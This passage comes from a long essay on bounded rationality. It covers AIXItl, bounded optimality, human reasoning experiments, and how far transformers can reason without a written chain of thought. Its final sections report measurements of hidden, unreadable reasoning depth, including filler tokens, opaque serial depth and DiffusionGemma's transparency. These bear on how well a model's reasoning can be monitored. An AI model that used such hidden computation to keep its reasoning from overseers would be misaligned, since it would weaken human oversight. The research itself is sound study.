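Hutter proved that, judged by AIXI's expected reward, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. The idea resembles the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, where hypotheses also promise rewards. Their agent tests the promises by experience, while AIXItl accepts a promise only if it comes with a proof. AIXItl therefore ignores a program that works very well but has no short proof that it doesn't overstate its reward.

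AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps for each action, and its search for proofs also takes exponential time. Even with l = 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, it has about 10³⁰ programs to run, which at a microsecond each would take about 40 million billion years per action. AIXItl also cannot decide how long to think. It gives every program the same maximum time, t, whether the decision is urgent or trivial.

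A bounded-optimal program is compared only with programs that run on the same machine. AIXItl outperforms programs limited to t steps by using about 2ˡ times as many steps, so it exceeds the limit set for the programs it is compared with. Even if a machine could run AIXItl, there would be no reason to think it was the best program for that machine.

### Who looks for the best program?

The main objection to bounded optimality is that it gives the agent's problem to a designer who may be unable to solve it. For example, one of the programs that fit into 8 megabytes is the best chess player, but Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they have not identified it.

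Even finding the best sequence of ready-made procedures can be hard. Forty procedures can form about a trillion sequences in order of increasing quality. Russell and Subramanian give a method that finds the best one in a number of steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. If the 40 procedures take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, the method needs only about 1.3 million steps. But L can be enormous if the running times are long or finely measured. John Binder proved that if a designer can only look up the probability of a deadline one moment at a time, any method needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case.

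The best program also depends on which environments the designer expects. With deadlines between 0 and 10 seconds, the sequence of three procedures and the second procedure alone were equally good. If the deadline instead falls between 0 and 4 seconds, the sequence is worth 0.10 and the second procedure is worth nothing, because it never finishes in time. If it falls between 0 and 20 seconds, the third procedure alone is worth 0.455 and the second 0.375. A designer who assumed the wrong deadlines would have proved a program optimal that was not optimal for the deadlines the agent actually faced.

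Designers can get some of this information from experience. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned procedure comes within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and the estimates of quality are off by at most 0.01, the resulting program is at most 0.04 worse than the best. They assume that the running times and the chances of each deadline are already known, and that the environment does not change while the agent learns.

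In practice, designers often settle the question with a time limit and a few rules of thumb. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues discuss programs that search for a good learning algorithm for a given set of data. Testing a candidate requires training it, which is slow, so the user usually sets a time limit. One such program, auto-sklearn, starts with algorithms that did well on earlier data. Another, ML-Plan, chooses when to stop looking for new candidates and start comparing the best ones more closely. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that any of these programs divides its time in a provably optimal way.

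The designer faces the same regress as the agent, since the designer also has to decide how long to look for a better program. But the designer's effort pays off each time the program runs. A mail sorter that handles six letters a minute sorts about three million a year, so weeks of work on a 7% improvement could easily be worthwhile, though they would be wasted on a machine that was going to sort only one letter.

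The standard is also trivial without repetition. If the designer knows exactly which situation the agent will face, the bounded-optimal program takes the right action without any reasoning, just as the best program for a single digit of π prints that digit. If R1's designers had known about the wagon and the bomb, they could have programmed it just to lift the battery off the wagon and leave the room.

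## What do people do when the answer already follows from what they know?

People, like R1, often face problems that nobody has prepared them for. Experimenters can give participants every fact they need and see whether they reach the answer. If the participants understand the task, any mistakes come from how they used the facts.

### Going through both cases

The computer scientist Hector Levesque devised a puzzle that most people get wrong. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

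The puzzle does not reveal whether Anne is married, but there are only two cases:

- If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried.
- If Anne is not married, Jack is a married person looking at her.

The answer is therefore "yes". According to University of Toronto Magazine, more than 80% of people get the problem wrong, usually by saying that the answer cannot be determined. The psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich studied this kind of problem in 2002. Solving it requires going through every possibility, a skill they called disjunctive reasoning.

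The puzzle takes very little computation. It would be at level 1 in a depth-bounded logic, since the agent only has to suppose that Anne is married and then that she is not. Stanovich has written that most people can reason through all the cases when told to, but rarely do so unprompted. Like R1, those who get it wrong could have drawn the conclusion but did not look for it. They aren't told whether Anne is married, so the question probably looks to them like one that thinking can't settle.

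### Cases that have not happened yet

Economists call working out what would be true if a certain event happened contingent reasoning. Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa tested it in 2014 with an election. A computer draws a ball that is either red or blue, and the participant votes on its colour together with two computerised voters. The participant wins if the majority is right. The computerised voters can see the ball, and the participant knows their rule. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a certain probability and red otherwise.

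The participant cannot see the ball but should always vote blue. If the two computers agree, they form a majority and the participant's vote changes nothing. If they disagree, one of them has voted blue, which never happens when the ball is red, so the ball must be blue.

Between 50% and 80% of participants did not vote this way, depending on how much feedback they got. Experience and hints did not remove the mistake. Participants did much better when they saw the computers' votes before voting themselves, so most of them could infer the colour from a disagreement they had seen. They found it hard to make the same inference about a disagreement that might not happen.

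Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) compared an uncertain problem with a certain one that needs the same arithmetic. In the uncertain problem, a company is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to a buyer. The buyer has to name a price without knowing the value, and the owner, who knows it, accepts any price that covers it.

| Price offered | If the company is worth 20 | If it is worth 120 | Average profit |
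|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Buyer gains 10 | No sale | 5 |
| 120 | Buyer loses 90 | Buyer gains 60 | −15 |

In the certain version there are two companies, one of each value, and the buyer's price goes to both. Offering 20 brings a profit of 10, and offering 120 brings a loss of 30. Both figures are twice the average profit in the uncertain version, so a buyer who cares only about average profit should choose the same price in both versions. Yet participants chose the better price much more often in the certain version. Counting arithmetic steps would not have predicted this difference. People seem to find it harder to reason about two cases when only one of them will be real.

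### Packing a knapsack

In the problems so far, one or two well-chosen steps are enough, but the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, can require a long search. Someone has a set of items, each with a value and a weight, and has to find the most valuable combination that stays within a weight limit.

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items each. Participants had two attempts at each problem and up to four minutes per attempt. A computer displayed the total value and weight of the items they had picked, so they didn't have to remember or add up the numbers. They earned more the closer they came to the best possible value.

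Participants found the best combination in 37.4% of attempts, but their selections averaged 97.4% of the best possible value. Filling the knapsack at random would have given 85.3%. Limited computation therefore lost them little value, but if only a perfect answer had counted, as it did for R1, they would have failed in 62.6% of attempts.

Participants tried about 14 full knapsacks per attempt, out of an average of 1,381 possible ones. Trying that many at random would have found the best one only about 10% of the time, so people searched systematically. They tended to start with the items that had the most value for their weight, which is the "greedy" method.

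The greedy method can fail on a tiny problem. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are one of 6 kg worth $9 and two of 5 kg worth $7 each. The greedy method takes the 6 kg item, which is worth the most per kilogram, and then has no room for another. The best choice is the two 5 kg items, worth $14 together. A program could find this by starting with each item in turn and filling the rest of the knapsack greedily.

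Murawski and Bossaerts measured a problem's difficulty by how many items a program has to choose before the greedy method can find the best solution. This number is 0 for the easiest problems and 1 for the example above. People succeeded less often when it was higher, and success rates on individual problems ranged from 2.7% to 74.4%. *Not so smart*, a 2023 experiment on stimulant drugs, used the same eight problems. Its participants solved about half of them, and they also succeeded less often when the number was higher.

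Participants in the 2016 study did not follow the stopping rule from the theory of the value of computation. They spent 172 seconds on an average attempt, but their selections had stopped improving long before that, so most of their search gained them nothing. Murawski and Bossaerts point out that satisficing does not explain this either, because a satisficer stops once a solution reaches the aspiration level. If the level had been too high to reach, people would have searched until time ran out, but they rarely did.

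Perhaps people kept searching after finding the best combination because they could not easily tell that it was the best. Checking a knapsack's value takes a moment, but showing that no other knapsack is better may require a long search. Those who found the best solution often found it quickly and apparently did not realise it was the best. Continuing to search would then be reasonable for someone who expected further improvement, although on average that expectation was wrong.

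### Do people find the same problems hard as computers do?

The greedy measure depends on a particular method, which people may not use. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) looked for measures that do not depend on any particular method. They gave people yes-or-no versions of two NP-complete problems and compared the results with those of a 2021 knapsack experiment. Each participant worked on 64 or 72 examples of one kind of problem.

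| Question | Size | Time limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a route through all the cities within a given length? | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Can the switches be set so that every light is on? | 5 switches | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Is there a knapsack worth at least a given amount? | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |

The task with the lights is a disguised version of checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Each switch is a proposition, and each light is a constraint that links three of them. With five propositions, the truth table has only 32 rows. Participants still got 13% of these problems wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

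In all three tasks, people made more mistakes on problems near the ratio of constraints at which computers also take longest to solve random problems. People spent about 5 seconds longer on these problems in the task with cities and 16 seconds longer in the task with switches. They were less accurate on the problems they spent longer on, so the extra time did not make up for the difficulty.

A finer measure of difficulty is how close the target is to the best achievable result. If the most valuable knapsack is worth $100, it is easy to tell whether you can reach $60 or $140, but hard to tell whether you can reach $98 or $102. This measure accounted for 74% of the variation in average accuracy between the city problems and 47% between the knapsack problems, but only 17% between the switch problems. Only in the switch problems did people miss solutions more often than they reported ones that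 did not exist. So what makes a problem hard for people is partly general and partly specific to the task.

Franco and colleagues also found that, on problems with no solution, people did better when the target was far out of reach. Someone who tried one combination after another would find all of these problems about equally hard, because every combination fails. People must therefore have been ruling out many combinations at once, much as a satisfiability solver does when it learns a new constraint.

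People probably spend longer on hard problems because they discover the difficulty as they go, rather than because they know it beforehand. The finer measure of difficulty can be calculated only by solving the problem or a harder version of it. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) discusses evidence that people do not set aside more effort in advance for a hard choice, and that early brain signals are unrelated to difficulty.

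### Putting a price on a sure sum

Economists have long known that people tend to pay more than the expected value of $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25, and less than the expected value of $22.50 for a 90% chance of it. With losses the pattern reverses. People also demand a possible gain of about $15 to $20 to accept an equal chance of losing $10. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) describes these patterns, and many economists take them to show what people want when they face risk.

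*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tests this by removing the risk from lotteries. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, such as 10 that contain $25 and 90 that contain nothing. In the lottery, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In what Oprea calls the mirror, the computer adds up the contents of all the boxes and pays a hundredth of the total, which in this example is $2.50 for certain. Participants chose between the boxes and a series of fixed sums of money, and Oprea used the sum at which they switched as their valuation.

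The experiments involved 673 people, 184 of them in the main one, and each person valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. A mirror is a fixed sum, so valuing it at anything else is a mistake. People overvalued small mirrors and undervalued large ones, and this pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, even in choices where the mirror could not produce a loss. People who misvalued the mirrors most also tended to show the strongest pattern in lotteries (correlation 0.62). About 82% of participants showed the pattern in mirrors, and only 14% showed it in lotteries alone.

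Oprea concludes that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the calculation at all. The arithmetic itself does not seem to have been the obstacle, since the results hardly changed when he tried descriptions with 4 boxes instead of 100, and with rounder sums. When 113 students did the task for five times the money, the pattern weakened in both lotteries and mirrors but did not disappear. Some weakening is expected if people think harder when more is at stake.

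### Were the participants confused?

Uri Simonsohn criticised the experiment on the blog Data Colada, drawing on work with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the questions that checked whether they understood the payments. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuations were correct for mirrors and followed prospect theory for lotteries. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10 boxes of $25 above 90 boxes of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier lottery experiments.

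Careless answers alone could produce Oprea's pattern. Someone who picks a number between $0 and $25 at random will say $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too little for one worth $22.50. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, adds that such noise would also create a correlation between people's valuations of lotteries and mirrors, because careless people are careless about both. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* tested the method and found that 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. Those who did not make this mistake valued mirrors much more accurately.

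Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train people. Participants had to correct each mistake before going on, and the rate of mistakes about the mirror's payments fell by more than half between the first question and the last. He also shows that, measured by the mean instead of the median, the pattern remains in the quarter who made no mistakes. Both statistics can be right, because if 60% of people value a $2.50 mirror correctly and 40% say $10, the median is $2.50 but the mean is $5.50. About three quarters of the wrong values were off in the direction that prospect theory describes.

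In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea argues that careless valuation is what he wanted to measure. People take shortcuts because valuing the boxes properly is hard work, and one shortcut is to drift towards the middle of the scale. But this holds only for participants who understood the payments. Someone who thought the mirror was a lottery lacked information about the task, so their answer doesn't show whether they could or would calculate.

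The experiment gives good evidence that a sizeable minority of people misvalue a sure sum when its description has many parts. It gives much weaker evidence that earlier findings about lotteries reflect the same shortcuts, because its participants were more erratic than those in earlier studies. Simpler experiments, in which people chose between just two options, have not settled this. People treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically in a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider, which Oprea cites, but quite differently in one by Wu, which Simonsohn cites.

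### Resource-rational analysis

Shortcuts may still be a sensible use of limited effort. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) call explaining the mind in this way resource-rational analysis. It applies bounded optimality to explaining an existing mind, whereas Russell and Subramanian wanted to design a new one. The researcher describes the problem a person faces, assumes a set of mental operations with a penalty for using each, and works out the strategy that makes the best use of them. Consul and colleagues score strategies much as Hay and colleagues do, by the average reward minus the penalties for the operations used. If people behave differently from the predicted strategy, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

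In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues used this approach to ask how many possibilities a person should imagine before deciding. They assume that people think by drawing mental samples, which means imagining each outcome about as often as they believe it would occur. For example, someone who thinks rain is 70% likely will imagine rain in about seven samples out of ten.

Suppose someone has to predict which of two things will happen, and the probability of the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Guessing at random is right 50% of the time. Predicting the outcome seen in a single sample is right 67% of the time, and predicting the majority outcome in three samples is right 70% of the time. Even with unlimited samples, predictions are right only 75% of the time, because the outcome itself is uncertain. The first sample therefore provides more than half of the possible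 improvement over guessing.

If carrying out a decision takes as long as drawing ten samples, a person who guesses can make about 50 correct decisions in the time it takes to draw 1,000 samples. Drawing one sample per decision raises that to about 61, while drawing three gives about 54. One sample is best whenever acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing one sample. For slower or more important decisions, it is better to draw more.

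The theory that people decide from one sample would explain probability matching. If one of two lights comes on 70% of the time, a person who always predicts that light will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict it on about 70% of occasions, which makes them right only about 58% of the time. Someone who decides from one sample would do the same. Psychologists had already known about matching for decades, however, so the theory explained it after the fact.

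Vul and Harold Pashler had found more direct evidence in 2008. They asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone. So the first guess had not used everything the person knew, as one would expect if it came from a small sample.

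### Can the costs explain anything?

A common objection is that a researcher who may choose the costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, the researcher can explain why people draw only one sample by assuming a high cost per sample, or why they draw five by assuming a lower one. Otto et al. (2026) strengthen this objection by reporting that cognitive neuroscience has no agreed explanation of why mental effort is costly. Without one, a proposed cost is hard to check independently.

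Defenders reply that researchers must keep the costs fixed once they have chosen them. A cost estimated from one task should predict behaviour in another, and raising the stakes should make people think more. Experimenters can also set the cost themselves. In the planning task that Consul and colleagues use, each location on a map hides a reward, and people pay a fee for every location they uncover before choosing a route. The fee takes the place of the mental cost, so the researcher can calculate the best strategy without guessing at mental effort. Earlier experiments with this task found that people's planning depended both on its cost and on how the rewards were arranged.

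The reply is good for those experiments, but participants in them paid a fee for facts they lacked. Extending it to private thought assumes that people ration their thinking in the same way. In the knapsack experiment the thinking was private, and people kept searching long after it had stopped helping. A researcher could explain this by supposing that they enjoyed the search or overestimated their chances, but would need separate evidence for that.

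### When a simple rule does better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than a method that uses more information and computation, provided the rule suits the environment. He calls this ecological rationality, and he objects to the idea that shortcuts trade accuracy for less effort.

His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person considers one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is a capital. The person stops at the first clue that favours one city and chooses that city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the rule as non-compensatory, meaning that no number of weaker clues can outweigh a stronger one.

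In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. They used 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. On the data used to set up the two methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, even though take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7.

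Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method is off on average, variance is how much its answers change from one set of data to another, and noise is what no method could predict. Suppose a bus is late on 40% of days. Someone who always assumes 50% has a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01 and no variance. Someone who uses the share of late days in n days of data has no bias but a variance of 0.24/n. With fewer than 24 days of data, the fixed guess is closer on average, because estimates from so short a record vary too much.

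This advantage comes from having too little data, so it would remain even if computation were unlimited. It also depends on what the simple rule is compared with. In 2018 Paula Parpart and colleagues showed that take-the-best is an extreme case of Bayesian inference, in which the reasoner starts with an infinitely strong assumption about how the clues work. In their tests, models with less extreme assumptions, which gave the weaker clues a little weight instead of ignoring them, predicted better.

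Gigerenzer's argument therefore applies to predictions from scarce data, where a simple rule can keep people from reading too much into a few observations. It does not excuse errors in problems that contain everything needed for the answer. The puzzle about Anne has no noise or sample to misread, so the people who said the answer could not be determined would have lost nothing by considering both cases.

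## Do language models leave known facts unused because they compute too little?

Nobody can count the steps of thought people take when they work on the puzzle about Anne. Researchers can come much closer with a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. They can add or remove steps while keeping the facts the same.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. Each token passes through the same number of layers, whether the model is completing a common phrase or solving a hard arithmetic problem.

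A layer can do many computations in parallel, but a step that needs another step's result usually has to wait for a later layer. A language model can get more steps by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it writes and reads back before answering, because each new token brings another pass through all the layers. A model that has to answer at once can use only latent reasoning, which is inference it carries out internally without writing intermediate steps. It might therefore know every fact it needs but run out of layers before it has combined them.

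### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Suppose a ball can lie in 60 orientations, and a language model has to name its final orientation after reading a list of rotations. The prompt contains every fact the model needs. If all the rotations were about the same axis, the model could add up the angles in any order, but with different axes the order matters. The model could still combine the first rotation with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, and then keep combining the results in pairs until one rotation is left. A list of 128 rotations takes seven rounds and each doubling of the list adds one more, but the model has a fixed number of layers.

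William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Some gates output the majority value of their inputs, which lets the circuits count. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's highly parallel design, which makes training at a huge scale possible, and they expect any other design that scales as well to have similar limits.

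Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of thought adds:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, the class that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the ball |
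| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Reasoning with Horn clauses is a problem in P, and a model with a long enough chain of thought can do it by writing down each new conclusion. Without a chain of thought, the model cannot handle sets of Horn clauses of every size unless TC⁰ equals P.

The "unless" is needed because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. The limit for the ball similarly assumes that TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹. The limit for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links assumes that TC⁰ differs from a class called NL. Most complexity theorists believe all three assumptions. If they were false, these problems would give no reason to think that a chain of thought extends what transformers can solve. Even with a chain of polynomial length, a transformer could not check every set of beliefs for consistency unless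 P equals NP.

The newer survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. With a chain of unlimited length, they can simulate any computer program.

But these limits concern inputs of unlimited length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that 32 layers are enough to tell whether two points are connected in any network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, a model can handle 2.1 billion points, since every two extra layers double the possible size of the network. They proved that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. A question that requires combining two facts needs far less computation, so if a large model fails to answer it, the theorems do not explain why.

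### One question, two lookups

Many models have nevertheless failed at such questions. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" To answer at once, a model has to do the following in a single pass:

1. It combines the words of the question and retrieves the performer, John Lennon.
2. In a later layer, it uses "John Lennon" to look up his spouse.
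3. It turns the result into the next token of its answer, "Yoko Ono".

Earlier research suggests that transformers store each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the fact about *Imagine* is in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's marriage is in layer 10. By the time the model has retrieved "John Lennon", it has already passed layer 10. If it writes the name down, the name goes through layer 10 on the next pass, and the model can then retrieve the fact about his marriage.

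If facts were spread over the layers at random, they would be in the right order about half the time. Models may also store some facts in several places, so bad ordering alone would leave them with an accuracy of about 50% or more.

Balesni and colleagues tested this with invented facts, so no model could have seen the answers before. They made up 693 trios such as Russ, his spouse Hay and her birthplace, a city called Showing. For 450 trios, the training data included both the single facts and examples of two-step questions with answers. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and then had to answer the two-step questions.

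All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-step questions when they could write a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then forced one of the models, Llama 3 8B, to store the first fact of each trio in its early layers and the second in later ones. It still failed, so storing the facts in the wrong order cannot be the whole explanation. Training the model to represent the middle name internally did not help either, because what it learned did not carry over to new questions.

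The same model did better in other conditions. It answered some two-step questions immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also answered some when only the first fact was invented. For example, it learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, and already knew who created Scala. In 17 sets of such questions, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the two-step questions. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered roughly 65%.

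Llama 3 8B has the same number of layers in every condition, so it has enough for two lookups. Balesni and colleagues suggest a different cause. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce Hay as an output, while learning "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use Hay as an input. The internal form that works as an output may not work as an input, and writing the name down converts one into the other. They did not test this idea and cannot explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference. But if they are right, a chain of thought can fix a failure that did not come from a shortage of steps.

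Models can also seem to reason when they do not. A model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "the United States" merely because it associates her with that country. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Even when models do combine facts, describing the process as successive lookups may be too simple. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps of a question line up with successive layers.

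### Adding steps while the facts stay the same

A better way to test whether a model computed too little is to give it more computation steps but no new facts. Researchers can let the model write a chain of thought, run some of its layers several times, or insert filler tokens with no content, such as a row of dots.

Blank filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but only repeating layers adds steps that depend on earlier ones. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an idealised transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If it also repeats a block of layers, and the number of repeats grows like log n, where n is the input length, it can solve further problems such as finding paths in networks. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), these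 results hardly depend on the details of the design.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ran the test on a problem equivalent to tracking the ball through its 60 orientations. They trained small transformers to write down the orientation after each rotation, and the models got every list of up to 128 rotations right. When He and colleagues replaced what the models had written with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

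They also trained models to answer without writing anything first. Models with 2 layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110, however long the list was. Since the facts and the task were the same for all of them, this is probably the cleanest evidence that a transformer can have all the information it needs and still fail because it can't compute enough steps.

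Not every failure in these experiments had that cause. Some models learned to write down only every second orientation, or even fewer, and did no better than guessing. Combining two rotations in one pass should be easy for a model with 4 layers, since others of that size followed 30, but these models had apparently not learned to do it in training. He and colleagues found something similar in a related task that a fixed number of layers can solve for lists of any length. For lists of 128, models without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the answers right, because they had not learned the solution in training.

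The same caution applies to large models. Qwen3-32B, an open model with dozens of layers, was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations when it wrote out its reasoning. With filler or nothing in place of the reasoning, it was right at most 3% of the time. It did equally badly on rotations that only have to be added up. A small two-layer transformer can learn to follow eight rotations, so four are not too many for Qwen3-32B's layers. It needs written steps because it has learned to do much less in one pass than its size would allow.

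Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the models could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on what the text said. But replacing the text with filler also removed the answer, and these models had learned to rely on writing, so the losses do not show how well models trained to answer at once could do.

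### What dots can do

Filler has a different effect when the model has not been relying on written steps. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two large open models questions to answer at once, with or without filler between the question and the answer. The filler was a row of dots, a count or the alphabet. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
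|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% to 72% | – |
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name, such as that of an Indian state's capital | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

Dots contain no information about tungsten, so the improvement must come from better use of information the models already had. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model could not compute an answer until it had processed the question.

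Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, these states held the first fact early in the filler, the second fact later and the sum just before the answer. When it was wrong, they held both facts but not the sum. Similarly, the robot R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon but did not work out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

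To test whether the model used these states, Brauer and colleagues replaced them with states from another question. When the task was to add a number to a fact, with 100 dots, the model then gave the other question's answer only 13% of the time, but the correct answer to that question became much more likely overall.

In the equations task, the intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers with filler as without it. As the theory of padding would suggest, the dots seem to have given the model more room for its usual calculation, not a longer series of dependent steps. So these models had enough layers but too little computation. A scrambled count as filler helped less than an orderly one, and another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the task with letters but not on addition.

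### What changed after 2024

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than without it. They warned that this might not hold for larger models. According to Brauer and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later found that several leading models of 2025 benefited from filler without any special training. On three-step questions, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

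Greenblatt also measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, could solve about half of the problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling every nine months. Repeating the problem in the prompt improves results substantially. A repeat gives the model extra positions to compute in, as filler does, and lets it read the problem again with the full text already in context. The times are rough because Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME participant would take, instead of timing people.

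More layers probably do not explain most of this improvement. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) introduced a measure of the longest series of dependent operations a model can carry out without a human-readable step in between. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this measure and found that it mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in open models. If the same is true of the models Greenblatt tested, they improved at answering immediately mainly by using their layers better.

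A different design could change this quickly. DiffusionGemma writes by revising a whole block of text over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its longest possible series of unreadable operations at 608,016, compared with 21,235 for a similar model that writes one token at a time. If people can read what DiffusionGemma passes from one round to the next, the limit falls to 23,571. A single inference may take many of these very small operations, and the models may not come close to the maximum.

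### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that it applies only to questions that the original fact answers. "Paris is a city" does not imply that any given city is Paris, so a model that does not reverse that sentence has made no mistake.

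The missing inference takes one step, so a shortage of layers is an unlikely cause. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts if its training data have the right form. With such data, a billion-parameter model answered 50% of reversed questions, up from almost none. Many researchers had thought the reversal curse was a basic limit of models that predict one token after another.

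Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for the part of training that lets a model recall a fact in reverse. Their models saw most facts in both directions, so they could learn that the relations were reversible, but saw the test facts in only one. Models trained in the ordinary way scored nearly 0% on the reversed test questions. Models trained to fill in hidden words, by two different methods, scored 86% and 45% on facts about invented celebrities. But accuracy fell to 0% with both methods when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The models could produce a name only if training had made them predict it from the rest of the fact.

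Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. Their internal states for the two were far apart, and a simple statistical test found no common pattern linking them. The test covered only linear patterns, so a more complicated link could exist.

A printed phone book has the same limitation. It lists the owner of 555 0142, but it is sorted by name, so a reader would have to search it entry by entry to find that number. In principle, a model with a long enough chain of thought could do the same by naming one person after another, recalling each one's spouse and stopping at Bob. This might work for the 1,000 names in one of the data sets that Coda-Forno and colleagues used, but hardly for everyone a large model has read about. The person who could check 43 × 37 = 1591 but not factor 1591 was in a similar position.

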